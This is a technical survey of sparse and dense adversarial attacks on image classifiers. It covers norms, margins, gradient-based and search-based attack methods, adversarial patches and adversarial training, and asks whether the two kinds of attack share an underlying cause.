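# Low-dimensional and high-dimensional adversarial attacks, and whether they share a cause

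## What sparse and dense attacks are, and what a common cause would mean

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the usual illustration, in which a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but gives it a different label after an attacker alters the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported such changes for deep networks. Simpler models already had the problem, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces attacks on linear spam filters back to 2004.

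A sparse attack changes a few input values, usually by a large amount, while a dense attack changes all or nearly all of them by a small amount each. Ordinary networks are vulnerable to both. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel out of 1,024 and fooled three networks on 22.6% to 35.2% of test images. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, tried both kinds of attack on a ResNet, a standard network, using samples of 100 images. Changing ten pixels by any amount fooled it on 85% of the images, and changing every value by at most 10 on the usual 0-to-255 scale fooled it on 83%.

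With rates that close, both attacks might exploit the same weakness. Deciding whether they do requires both experiments and a definition of "the same weakness." Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, but the distinction between sparse and dense attacks also applies to video, where NIST calls attacks that alter a few frames "sparse" and attacks that alter every frame "dense."

### Classifiers, boundaries and margins

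An image classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a label. The list has one number for each colour channel of each pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the common practice of scaling each number to between 0 and 1. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset, therefore becomes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest one.

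The decision boundary is the set of points where the two leading scores tie. An attacker has to move the picture across it. With only two classes a single score f(x) is enough, positive for one class and negative for the other, and the boundary lies where f(x) = 0. The gradient of f lists how strongly the score responds to a small change in each input value. Together the score and the gradient give an estimate of the margin, which is the distance from the picture to the boundary:

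$$m(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that this distance is exact when the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so the formula is reliable only close to the picture.

Suppose an image has two grey pixels, x₁ and x₂, both at 0.9, and its score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 = 1.3. The gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the margin is 1.3/5 = 0.26. An attacker can reach the boundary by lowering x₁ by 0.156 and x₂ by 0.208. An attacker who can change only one pixel should choose x₂ and lower it by 0.325. If both pixels fall by the same amount, 0.186 each is enough. The image is therefore 0.26, 0.325 or 0.186 from the boundary, depending on how distance is measured, and a claim that an image has a "small margin" is incomplete without the measure.

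### Measuring the size of a change

Four measures do nearly all the work in this literature. Three of them come from one formula, the p-norm of a perturbation v:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_i |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the ℓp norm adds up the absolute changes (ℓ1). With p = 2, it gives the ordinary Euclidean length (ℓ2). As p grows without limit, it approaches the largest single change (ℓ∞). ℓ0 counts the values that changed. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, while others count each colour value separately.

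A budget is the largest perturbation an attacker may use, stated in one of these measures. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) defines the allowed perturbations as all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε that keep every value of x + δ between 0 and 1. An ℓ0 budget produces sparse attacks and an ℓ∞ budget produces dense ones. Kotyan and Vargas write that the attacker perturbs "a few pixels strongly" under an ℓ0 budget and "all pixels slightly" under an ℓ∞ budget, and can mix the two under ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets.

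Euclidean length alone does not distinguish sparse attacks from dense ones. In a 32 by 32 colour picture, moving every value by 8/255, a common default for dense attacks, gives a change of almost the same length as turning a single pixel from black to white.

| Measure | Every value moves by 8/255 | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, counting values | 3,072 | 3 |
| ℓ0, counting pixels | 1,024 | 1 |
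| ℓ1 | about 96 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | about 1.739 | about 1.732 |
| ℓ∞ | about 0.031 | 1 |

The two perturbations have almost the same ℓ2 length, but the dense one is about 32 times larger in ℓ1 and the sparse one is about 32 times larger in ℓ∞. Knowing only that two attacks needed the same ℓ2 change therefore tells us very little about whether they changed the picture in the same way. Perturbations of equal length can also differ in effect. Raising every value by 8/255 only brightens the photograph a little, and a dense attacker gains power by choosing whether to raise or lower each value. A sparse attacker is also limited by each pixel's starting value, because a mid-grey pixel can move by only half the range before it reaches 0 or 1.

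Even specialists can confuse these measures. Kotyan and Vargas give 765 as the largest possible ℓ2 change of one pixel on the 0 to 255 scale, but that is the ℓ1 size (3 × 255), and the ℓ2 size is about 442. The error doesn't affect their point that a low ℓ2 budget does not by itself keep a picture legible, because they constructed an unrecognisable picture with an ℓ2 change of only 356, less than either figure.

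An ℓ1 attack can turn out sparser than it needs to be. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) took three established ℓ1 attacks, kept the total budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. They measured "effective support", the square of the ℓ1 size divided by the square of the ℓ2 size, which roughly counts the values that carry the change. (For the two perturbations in the table, it is 3,072 and 3.) Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective support nearly tripled.

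The attacks could do this because they were able to redistribute the change as they searched. When the experimenters instead clipped finished perturbations, the success rate fell by up to 88 percentage points more. On one CIFAR-10 network, a cap of 16/255 lowered an attack's success only from 96.0% to 92.7%. An attacker who uses the test's full ℓ1 budget of 4 under that cap must change at least 64 of the 3,072 values, or about 2% of the picture. Sparse and dense are thus the ends of a scale, and some attacks that produce very sparse changes could have made denser ones and still succeeded. How much denser varied considerably with the attack and the network, and varied more in networks trained to resist attack.

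A sparse attacker can also limit how much each value changes. Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* that large changes to single pixels may make a sparse attack noticeable, so they keep the number of changed pixels small and also bound the size of each change.

### Two senses of "low-dimensional"

Su and colleagues use "low dimension" to describe sparse attacks. An attacker who may change only d values can move a picture only within a d-dimensional slice of the input space, parallel to the axes. If d is 1, the slice is a line. The attacker chooses a new slice for every picture. Kotyan and Vargas count five numbers to search over in a one-pixel attack on a colour image, two for the position and three for the colour, compared with 3,072 in a dense attack on the same image.

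*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) uses "low-dimensional" differently, for attacks confined to combinations of k fixed directions, where k is much smaller than the number of input values and each direction may change every pixel. "Subspace attack" is a clearer name for this. The extreme case is k = 1, a universal perturbation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) demonstrated that adding one fixed pattern to photographs can change the label of most of them. Such a pattern is fully dense, but it has only one degree of freedom because the attacker controls only its strength and sign. The uniform brightening in the table is a harmless example, with 3,072 changed values and one degree of freedom.

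The senses sometimes coincide. An attacker who alters the same pixel in every image of a class changes one coordinate and has one degree of freedom. There are also intermediate cases. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs, that perturbed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000 and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. But a result about subspaces does not necessarily apply to sparse attacks. Dohmatob and colleagues prove their bounds for an ℓ2 budget, and *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) links the choice of p to how quickly success grows with the dimension of the subspace.

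### Adversarial training and the attacker's access

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the network's architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Sparse and dense attacks can each be white-box or black-box. The distinction still matters for comparisons, because an attack may fail because the attacker lacks information, even though the network is no less fragile.

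Adversarial training is the best-known defence. While the network learns, the developer keeps attacking the training images, and trains the network on the attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

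The inner part is a search for the perturbation δ, within the allowed set S, that maximizes the network's error L. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters θ to make that worst error small on average. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests. According to NIST, this kind of training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images and takes much more computation.

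The formula covers only perturbations in S. Suppose S contains every perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of at most 8/255. Flipping a pixel from black to white is a change of about 32 times that limit, so training never includes it and provides no guarantee against it.

### Four meanings of "common cause"

When researchers say that sparse and dense attacks have the same cause, they could be claiming any of four things.

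The claim may be about a mathematical mechanism, meaning a general property of the function the network computes. The best-known candidate is over-linearity, which *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) summarises as a linear relationship between the change in the input and the change in the output. Carlini and Wagner mention an older, competing explanation, that highly non-linear networks have isolated blind spots.

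The common cause may instead lie in features, meaning patterns in the data that the network computes and uses as evidence for a class. Both attacks would then succeed by tampering with the same evidence. NIST gives reliance on fragile patterns that people do not use as a possible explanation of adversarial examples in general. Some evidence suggests that different attack algorithms converge on common content. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations from different algorithms grew more alike when averaged across independent networks, and that recognisable shapes, such as a frog, emerged. It also notes that other factors may be involved. Testing the shared-feature claim directly would require comparing a sparse attack with a dense one.

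Another possibility is a flaw in how the network represents what it has learned, in which case the patterns in the data may be sound. A network may store more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap and interfere. This is called superposition, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names it as the cause in its title.

Finally, the claim may be practical: whatever protects a network against one attack also protects it against the other.

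The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. Suppose a classifier for the 3,072-value picture computes its score as 10 times the value x₁, plus 0.1 times each of the other values, minus a constant. Take an image that scores 5, with x₁ at its maximum of 1 and no other value below 8/255. A sparse attacker sets x₁ to 0, which lowers the score by 10. A dense attacker lowers every value by 8/255, which lowers the score by about 9.95. Both attacks change the label through the same mechanism, because the score is a weighted sum. But they tamper with almost entirely different evidence, since the sparse attacker changes only x₁, while about 9.63 of the dense attacker's 9.95 comes from the other values.

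Suppose the developer now cuts the weight on x₁ to 0.1 and resets the constant so that the image scores 5 again. The best attack on a single value now fails because it lowers the score by only 0.1, but the dense attack, which works by the same mechanism, still succeeds because it lowers the score by about 9.64.

The two attacks could also share a cause in the features they exploit or in how the network represents features, and either could happen without the other. Both attacks might exploit a fine texture that does predict the class in photographs, even in a network that stores every feature separately. Two attacks could also disturb different patterns in a picture but work through the same part of the network, where many features are crowded together. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network often fools another trained on a different subset of the data. This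 counts against explanations based on the accidents of a single network, but it does not decide between features and representation, because networks trained on similar data may also crowd their features in similar ways.

A shared remedy also doesn't establish a shared mechanism. If training a model on both kinds of attack makes it resist both, the training may have repaired two separate faults. Similarly, one detector can pick up two kinds of disturbance. *USAD* (2026) presents a statistical detector of attacked inputs, designed mainly for dense attacks, and tests it on ℓ1 attacks and on sparse attacks that alter between 10 and 100 pixels. The detector caught essentially all of them in nearly every setting, with false alarms under control. Yet the paper describes the distortions from sparse attacks as "qualitatively different" from those of dense attacks.

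Early evidence on adversarial training is mixed. Kotyan and Vargas tested a ResNet adversarially trained on dense attacks. An attack that could change every value by up to 3 steps out of 255 succeeded on 12% of images, compared with 71% for the ordinary network. An attack that changed three pixels succeeded on 52% of images for both networks. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that ℓ1-type attacks generally become less sparse after adversarial training, and interprets this as a sign of added robustness, particularly against sparse perturbations. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how sparse the attacks are, not how often attacks on a few pixels succeed. Kotyan and Vargas's three-pixel result is evidence against a shared remedy, not against a shared cause. Repairing the classifier with the heavy weight on x₁ would likewise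 help more against dense attacks than sparse ones, even though both work through a single weighted sum.

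## How the attacks find their perturbations

An attacker searches for a change that raises the network's error. A dense attacker only has to decide whether to raise or lower each value, and the gradient gives the direction for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once. A sparse attacker must also decide which values to change, which makes the search much harder.

### Dense attacks

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest dense attack. It takes a single step:

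$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the error. The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the error, and works backwards through the layers to find the gradient of the error with respect to x. The sign function turns each non-zero entry of the gradient into +1 or −1. The attacker multiplies these signs by the budget ε and adds the result to the picture, which changes each corresponding value by exactly ε.

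The sign is the best choice because of the way an ℓ∞ budget works. If g is the gradient, a small change δ raises the error by approximately

$$g\cdot\delta = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

The budget limits each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε. Value i can therefore contribute at most ε|gᵢ|, by moving the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient. Moving one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so the attacker has no reason to leave any value unchanged.

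The same gradient gives different attacks under other budgets. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best small change is proportional to the gradient. An ℓ1 budget limits the total size of the changes, so the attacker should change the value with the largest gradient until that value reaches 0 or 1, then move on to the next.

In the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, the sign rule changes each pixel by 0.186, which is the score of 1.3 divided by the sum of the weights, 3 + 4. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for linear classifiers that changes every value by twice the amount this rule gives, which reverses the score's sign but keeps its size.

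The sign rule also discards the size of each gradient. A value with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 10, so an FGSM perturbation covers the whole picture even when the output depends almost entirely on a few values. The perturbation is dense because of the budget, so its density is not evidence that the network relies on everything the attacker changed.

FGSM is optimal only if the gradient stays the same over the whole step, which in a deep network it generally doesn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues write the update as

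$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π returns the picture to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. For an ℓ∞ budget this just means clipping each value to within ε of its original, and to between 0 and 1. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. If the sign flips on the way, the value turns back. FGSM is the special case of one step of size ε.

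### Why sparse attacks are harder to find

If the score were a weighted sum, the attacker could find the sparsest attack by ranking the pixels by the largest drop each could cause on its own, then changing them in that order until the label flipped. In a deep network, however, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, so the best pair may not contain the best single pixel. A 32 by 32 picture has 1,024 pixels, 523,776 pairs and about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten, and the attacker must also choose a colour for each changed pixel.

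Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, note that minimising ℓ0, the number of changed values, is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. Gradient-based search can't minimise this count directly, because a change of 0.001 counts as much as a change of 1, and shrinking a change doesn't lower the count unless it reaches zero. Practical attacks either search without gradients or replace the count with a smoother function.

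### Sparse search without gradients

The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them and keeping the better ones. Each candidate is one choice of pixel and colour. The attacker starts with 400 random candidates and in each round creates 400 children by the rule

$$\text{child} = a + 0.5\,(b - c)$$

where a, b and c are randomly chosen members of the population. (Su and colleagues print a plus sign inside the brackets, but the standard method uses the difference.) If the three candidates lie in columns 10, 14 and 12, the child lies in column 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11. A child replaces its parent only if it does better, either by lowering the probability of the correct class or by raising that of a chosen wrong class. The search stops after 100 rounds at most. It needs only the network's output probabilities,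 but it needs a lot of them: an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations per adversarial picture on the CIFAR-10 networks.

The success rates of 22.6% to 35.2% in the previous section apply to CIFAR-10 pictures the networks had classified correctly. The same paper's better-known rates of 63.5% to 72.9% come from a noisier version of the dataset, and that test also included pictures the networks already got wrong. On 150 ImageNet pictures, changing one of 51,529 pixels fooled AlexNet, an early deep network, about 16% of the time.

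On the noisier data, random search did surprisingly well against two of the networks. It succeeded on 49.7% and 41.7% of pictures, compared with 68.7% and 72.9% for evolutionary search, so vulnerable pixels were evidently common. Against the third network, random search succeeded on only 15.6% of pictures and evolutionary search on 63.5%, so a weak search could easily have made that network look robust.

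Croce and Hein's CornerSearch attack uses a ranking instead of evolution. It first tries every pixel in eight extreme colours, the combinations of zero and full red, green and blue, which makes 8,192 trials for a CIFAR-10 picture. If none of them changes the label, the attacker ranks the trials by how far each moved the scores towards a wrong class, and then combines changes drawn at random from the best 100. The draw favours the top of the list, with the first change 199 times as likely to be picked as the hundredth. The attacker starts with two pixels and adds more until the label changes or the number of pixels reaches a limit.

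This method relies on the assumption that pixels with strong individual effects also have strong effects together. This is exactly true for a weighted sum but only roughly true for a deep network. The method worked well on CIFAR-10, where half of the successful attacks needed two pixels or fewer.

Croce and Hein's less visible version of the attack changes only a pixel's brightness, by an amount that depends on the surroundings:

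$$y_{ij} = (1 + \lambda_i\sigma_{ij})\,x_{ij}, \qquad |\lambda_i| \le \kappa$$

Here xᵢⱼ is colour channel j of pixel i, λᵢ is the strength the attacker chooses for that pixel, and κ caps the strength. The factor σᵢⱼ measures how much the colour varies between the pixel and its immediate neighbours. It is the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation, so a pixel in a clear sky or along a straight horizontal or vertical edge cannot change.

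Attacks succeed less often when their changes must be hard to see. When CornerSearch could change ten pixels freely, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only 2.2% of pictures correctly. With the brightness restriction and a limit of 100 pixels, the network still classified 27.6% correctly under the more successful of two attacks.

### Sparse search with gradients

SparseFool treats the decision boundary as flat near the picture. Modas and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that the boundaries of deep networks curve little around natural pictures. The attack works as follows:

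1. Run DeepFool, an ℓ2 attack, to find a nearby point on the boundary.
2. Compute the direction at right angles to the boundary at that point. Its components give the influence of each input value on crossing the boundary.
3. Change the most influential value far enough to reach the flat boundary. If it hits a limit first, leave it there and continue with the next most influential value.
4. Check the label. If it has not changed, because the real boundary curves away, repeat from the new picture.

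Suppose the attacker may lower each pixel of the two-pixel classifier by at most 0.2. Lowering the second pixel by 0.2 reduces the score from 1.3 to 0.5, and lowering the first by 0.167 reduces it to zero.

A version of the attack without the limits in the third step fooled VGG-16, a standard network, on almost all ImageNet pictures by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new values were impossible colours. Clipping them to the valid range reduced the success rate to 13%. SparseFool keeps values within that range from the beginning and succeeded on every picture, but it changed more of the pixels, 0.18%.

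SparseFool minimises ℓ1 as a substitute for ℓ0, so it doesn't always find the sparsest attack. Modas and colleagues compared it with the one-pixel attack, which uses an evolutionary search, and allowed that attack more pixels until it succeeded. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the one-pixel attack needed only 0.15% to 0.2% of the pixels, while SparseFool needed 1.07% to 1.27%. However, the one-pixel attack took 103 to 167 seconds per image, and SparseFool took less than one second.

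PGD can also produce sparse attacks. Croce and Hein keep the repeated gradient steps but change the projection. After each step, the attacker keeps the changes to only k pixels, chosen so that the result stays as close as possible to the updated picture, and restores all the others. With ten pixels, this attack left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network correct on 7.0% of pictures, not far from CornerSearch's 2.2%. The gradient can therefore guide both sparse and dense attacks, at least on this network.

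Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With their setting of σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.909 and a change of 0.01 as 0.091. The approximation falls smoothly as a change shrinks, so it has a useful gradient. The attacker divides the total count by the number of input values, adds a penalty that is at least 1 until the label changes and 0 afterwards, and minimises the result. The scaled count never exceeds 1, so the attacker prioritises changing the label and then reduces the number of changes.

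In each round of σ-zero, the attacker takes a gradient step and then resets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the picture fools the network and falls when it doesn't. Most of the sparsity comes from this reset. When Cinà and colleagues removed it but kept the smooth count in the objective, in a test on one CIFAR-10 network, the median attack changed 3,070 of the 3,072 values, compared with 32 for the full method.

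On an ordinary ResNet-18, σ-zero changed a median of five values per picture across 1,000 ImageNet pictures. This median somewhat understates the changes needed, because the network misclassifies nearly a quarter of ImageNet pictures without any attack, and those count as successes with zero changes. The same rule applied to the competing attacks, though. With a limit of 100 changed values, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of pictures, the best version of the gradient-based Sparse-PGD on 95.4%, and Sparse-RS, a random search without gradients, on 89.3%.

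The table gives the main results for the four attacks. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, and MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The share is a median for the last three attacks.

| Attack | Dataset | Share changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% of pixels | 22.6% to 35.2% |
| One-pixel | ImageNet | 0.002% of pixels | 16.0% |
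| SparseFool | MNIST | 1.66% of pixels | 99.9% |
| SparseFool | CIFAR-10 | 1.07% to 1.27% of pixels | 100% |
| SparseFool | ImageNet | 0.14% to 0.29% of pixels | 100% |
| CornerSearch | MNIST | 0.89% of pixels | 97.4% |
| CornerSearch | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% of pixels | 99.6% |
| CornerSearch | Restricted ImageNet | 0.1% of pixels | 93.3% |
| σ-zero | CIFAR-10, four networks trained to resist attack | 0.36% to 1.04% of values | 100% |
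| σ-zero | ImageNet, ordinary network | 0.003% of values | 100% |

The rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the networks differ and σ-zero counts colour values while the other attacks count pixels. Its five values could span two to five pixels.

Newer sparse attacks have followed σ-zero. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends the smoothed count from single values to whole pixels and groups of pixels, and controls the size of the change to each pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents another attack for testing robustness to changes in a few pixels. Every figure in the table is an upper limit on the number of changes an attacker needs, and a better search could lower it.

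### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a visible change confined to one connected region of an image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed patches that an attacker can print and place in almost any scene. When they put a sticker designed for the class "toaster" on a table, a network classified a photograph of the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence.

The attacker cannot tailor a patch to one picture, because the same patch has to work in scenes the attacker has never seen. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the solution, which is to optimise the patch over many pictures, positions and transformations at once. In symbols, the attacker looks for

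$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log P(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

where A pastes the patch p into picture x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation, and ŷ is the class the attacker wants. The patch that wins is the one that makes ŷ most probable on average.

Patches need many more pixels than the attacks in the table. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) used round patches covering 5% of the picture against ResNet-50, roughly 20 times the share that SparseFool changed on networks of similar size. SparseFool computes a new perturbation for every picture and can put the pixels wherever they work best, while a patch has to work in any scene and from any position. The success of patches shows that a strong local pattern can outweigh the evidence in the rest of the picture.

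### Strong places and weak signals

A successful sparse attack shows that the network's output depends heavily on a few places, and the position of the change matters a great deal. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) applied the colour changes from successful one-pixel attacks on a ResNet to random pixels instead, and only 3.1% still worked. Modas and colleagues set randomly chosen values in ImageNet pictures to 0 or 255, changing about as many values as SparseFool did. This fooled the networks on 9.6% to 18.2% of pictures, while SparseFool fooled them on all. Modas's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), also reports a qualitative link between the places that sparse attacks change and the meaningful parts of the picture.

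A rough calculation also suggests that some places in a picture matter far more than others. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture had equal influence and their effects simply added up, turning one pixel from black to white would have the same effect as moving every value by 3/3,072 of its range, which is a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Any picture whose classification could be changed by one pixel could then also be misclassified after a dense change smaller than the possible error from rounding its colours. The networks could be that fragile, but the random-pixel tests support the explanation that some places matter more.

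Dense attacks reveal a different weakness because they cannot move any value by more than ε. They cannot exploit a single place that responds only to a large change, so they have to add up many small effects. These effects can differ in size, and a few hundred values might produce most of the total effect while the rest change only because the budget allows it. An attack's success does not show whether its effect is concentrated in this way or spread evenly. Testing this requires limiting which values the attacker may change.

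Su and colleagues argue that the accumulation of small changes "might not be necessary" to explain why networks are fragile, since changing a single pixel can be enough to fool one. Their result shows that some attacks don't need changes to accumulate across many input values, but it doesn't explain dense attacks, in which each change is too small to do what the single pixel did. The one-pixel attack also succeeded less often. In the figures they list for one type of network on CIFAR-10, it worked on 35.2% of pictures, compared with 97.9% for an earlier search that changed about 33 pixels and 93.7% for FGSM, which changed all 1,024.

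### How one changed pixel spreads through a network

A change that is sparse in the picture may not stay sparse inside the network. Vargas and Su followed one-pixel changes through a ResNet with what they call propagation maps. At each layer, the network computes many grids of numbers, known as feature maps. The experimenters subtracted the maps for the attacked picture from those for the original and, at each position, took the largest difference:

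$$PM_i = \max_k\left(FM_{i,k} - FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k}\right)$$

where i is the layer and k the individual feature map. A second version takes the average over k instead.

In one successful attack on a CIFAR-10 image, the disturbance began as a small spot and spread as it passed through the layers. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the feature map, and in places the difference from the original map was close to that map's largest value. Averages over 318 successful attacks showed the same general spread.

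The spread is expected. With 3 by 3 filters, a pixel can influence an area 3 positions wide after one layer and 5 after two, so a pixel in the middle of a 32 by 32 picture can influence every edge after 16 layers. The more informative finding is that the disturbance can stay strong over that distance, since it might have faded as the network combined it with unchanged values.

Yet strong spreading did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. One failed change faded almost completely by the last layer. A second spread at least as strongly as the successful example and lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, not quite enough to change the label. A third also spread strongly but lowered the confidence only from 100% to 99%. The averages over 682 failures looked much like those for the successes, except that the failed changes tended to start farther from the centre and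 to spread more evenly. Success presumably depends on whether the disturbance pushes the final scores towards another class, and the maps show only the disturbance's size.

Vargas and Su also moved each successful change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels. The moved change still worked 31.3% of the time on the ResNet, ten times the rate for random pixels, and 33.1% of the time on LeNet, a much simpler network. They conclude that the vulnerable unit is a receptive field, the region of the picture that feeds into one position in a later layer, and that neighbouring pixels are equally vulnerable. The results support the claim that regions are vulnerable, but not that neighbouring pixels are equally so. They describe running this test once for each successful attack, so moving the change by one pixel made about two thirds of the attacks fail.

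Vargas and Su hypothesize that an attack may work by drawing the network's processing away from the important parts of a picture. A one-pixel change may also have grown into a widespread disturbance by the time the network chooses a label, and this possibility matters more to the question of a common cause. If it is right, sparse and dense attacks could look completely different in the picture and still disturb the later layers in similar ways. Vargas and Su mapped only one-pixel changes, so testing this would require the same maps for dense attacks on the same pictures.

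## The view that both follow from near-linear behaviour in many dimensions

If a network's score behaves almost like a weighted sum of its inputs, one formula gives both the best dense attack and the best sparse one. The idea goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

The argument starts from the precision of a digital image. An image with 8 bits per value discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes of that size. But if the classifier's score is a weighted sum of n values, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the most harmful direction changes the score by εmn. The limit ε doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the effect grows with n, so in a large enough image many invisible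 changes add up to a large change in the score.

This argument is about dense attacks, so to see what it implies for sparse ones, we need to know the distance to the decision boundary under each measure.

### The smallest change that crosses a flat boundary

Take a two-class score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. To reach the boundary, the attacker needs a perturbation δ with w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality, a standard result, limits how much any perturbation can move the score:

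$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. Any δ that reaches the boundary must therefore have a p-norm of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖_q, and some perturbation always achieves this minimum:

$$\min_{\delta:\,f(x+\delta)=0}\|\delta\|_p = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_q}$$

The distance to the boundary is the score gap divided by the dual norm of the weights. The divisor is the sum of the absolute weights under an ℓ∞ budget, their Euclidean length under ℓ2, and the largest absolute weight under ℓ1. The two-pixel classifier in the first section has a score of 1.3, so its three distances are 1.3/7 ≈ 0.186, 1.3/5 = 0.26 and 1.3/4 = 0.325.

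For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the perturbation that achieves the minimum is

$$\delta_i = -f(x)\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,|w_i|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^q}$$

As p grows, q falls towards 1 and the exponent q − 1 towards 0, so every value with a non-zero weight moves by the same amount, which is the sign rule of the dense attack. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and the value with the largest weight receives more and more of the change, until it is the only one that moves. For fixed weights, the best attack therefore changes gradually from dense to sparse as p falls.

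### The largest-weights rule

ℓ0 is not a true norm and has no dual, but the ranking described in the previous section gives the best ℓ0 attack on a weighted sum. If each value can move by at most r, the attacker should change the k values with the largest weights, and the attack succeeds when

$$r\left(|w|_{(1)} + |w|_{(2)} + \dots + |w|_{(k)}\right) \ge |f(x)|$$

where |w|₍₁₎ is the largest absolute weight, |w|₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on.

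In a simple example, a linear classifier takes the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, and an attacker who can change each value by up to 1 must close a score gap of 1. If all the weights are 0.01, they sum to 30.72, so a dense attack reaches the boundary by changing every value by 1/30.72, or about 0.033. A sparse attack gains at most 0.01 from each value, so it must change 100 of them. If ten of the weights are instead 1.0, the sum grows to 40.62 and the change needed for the dense attack falls only to about 0.025, but the sparse attack now needs to change only one value.

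| | All weights 0.01 | Ten weights 1.0, the rest 0.01 | Ten weights 1.0, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attack: change to each value (ℓ∞) | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Length of the shortest attack (ℓ2) | 1.80 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Sparse attack: values changed by 1 (ℓ0) | 100 | 1 | 1 |

This is the strongest case for a common mechanism. Both attackers use the same weights, and neither needs the network to have any flaw beyond the fact that it is a weighted sum. But the two attacks depend on different properties of those weights. The ten heavy weights make up only a quarter of the total, so they make the dense attack about a quarter smaller, while the sparse attacker needs to change only a hundredth as many values as before.

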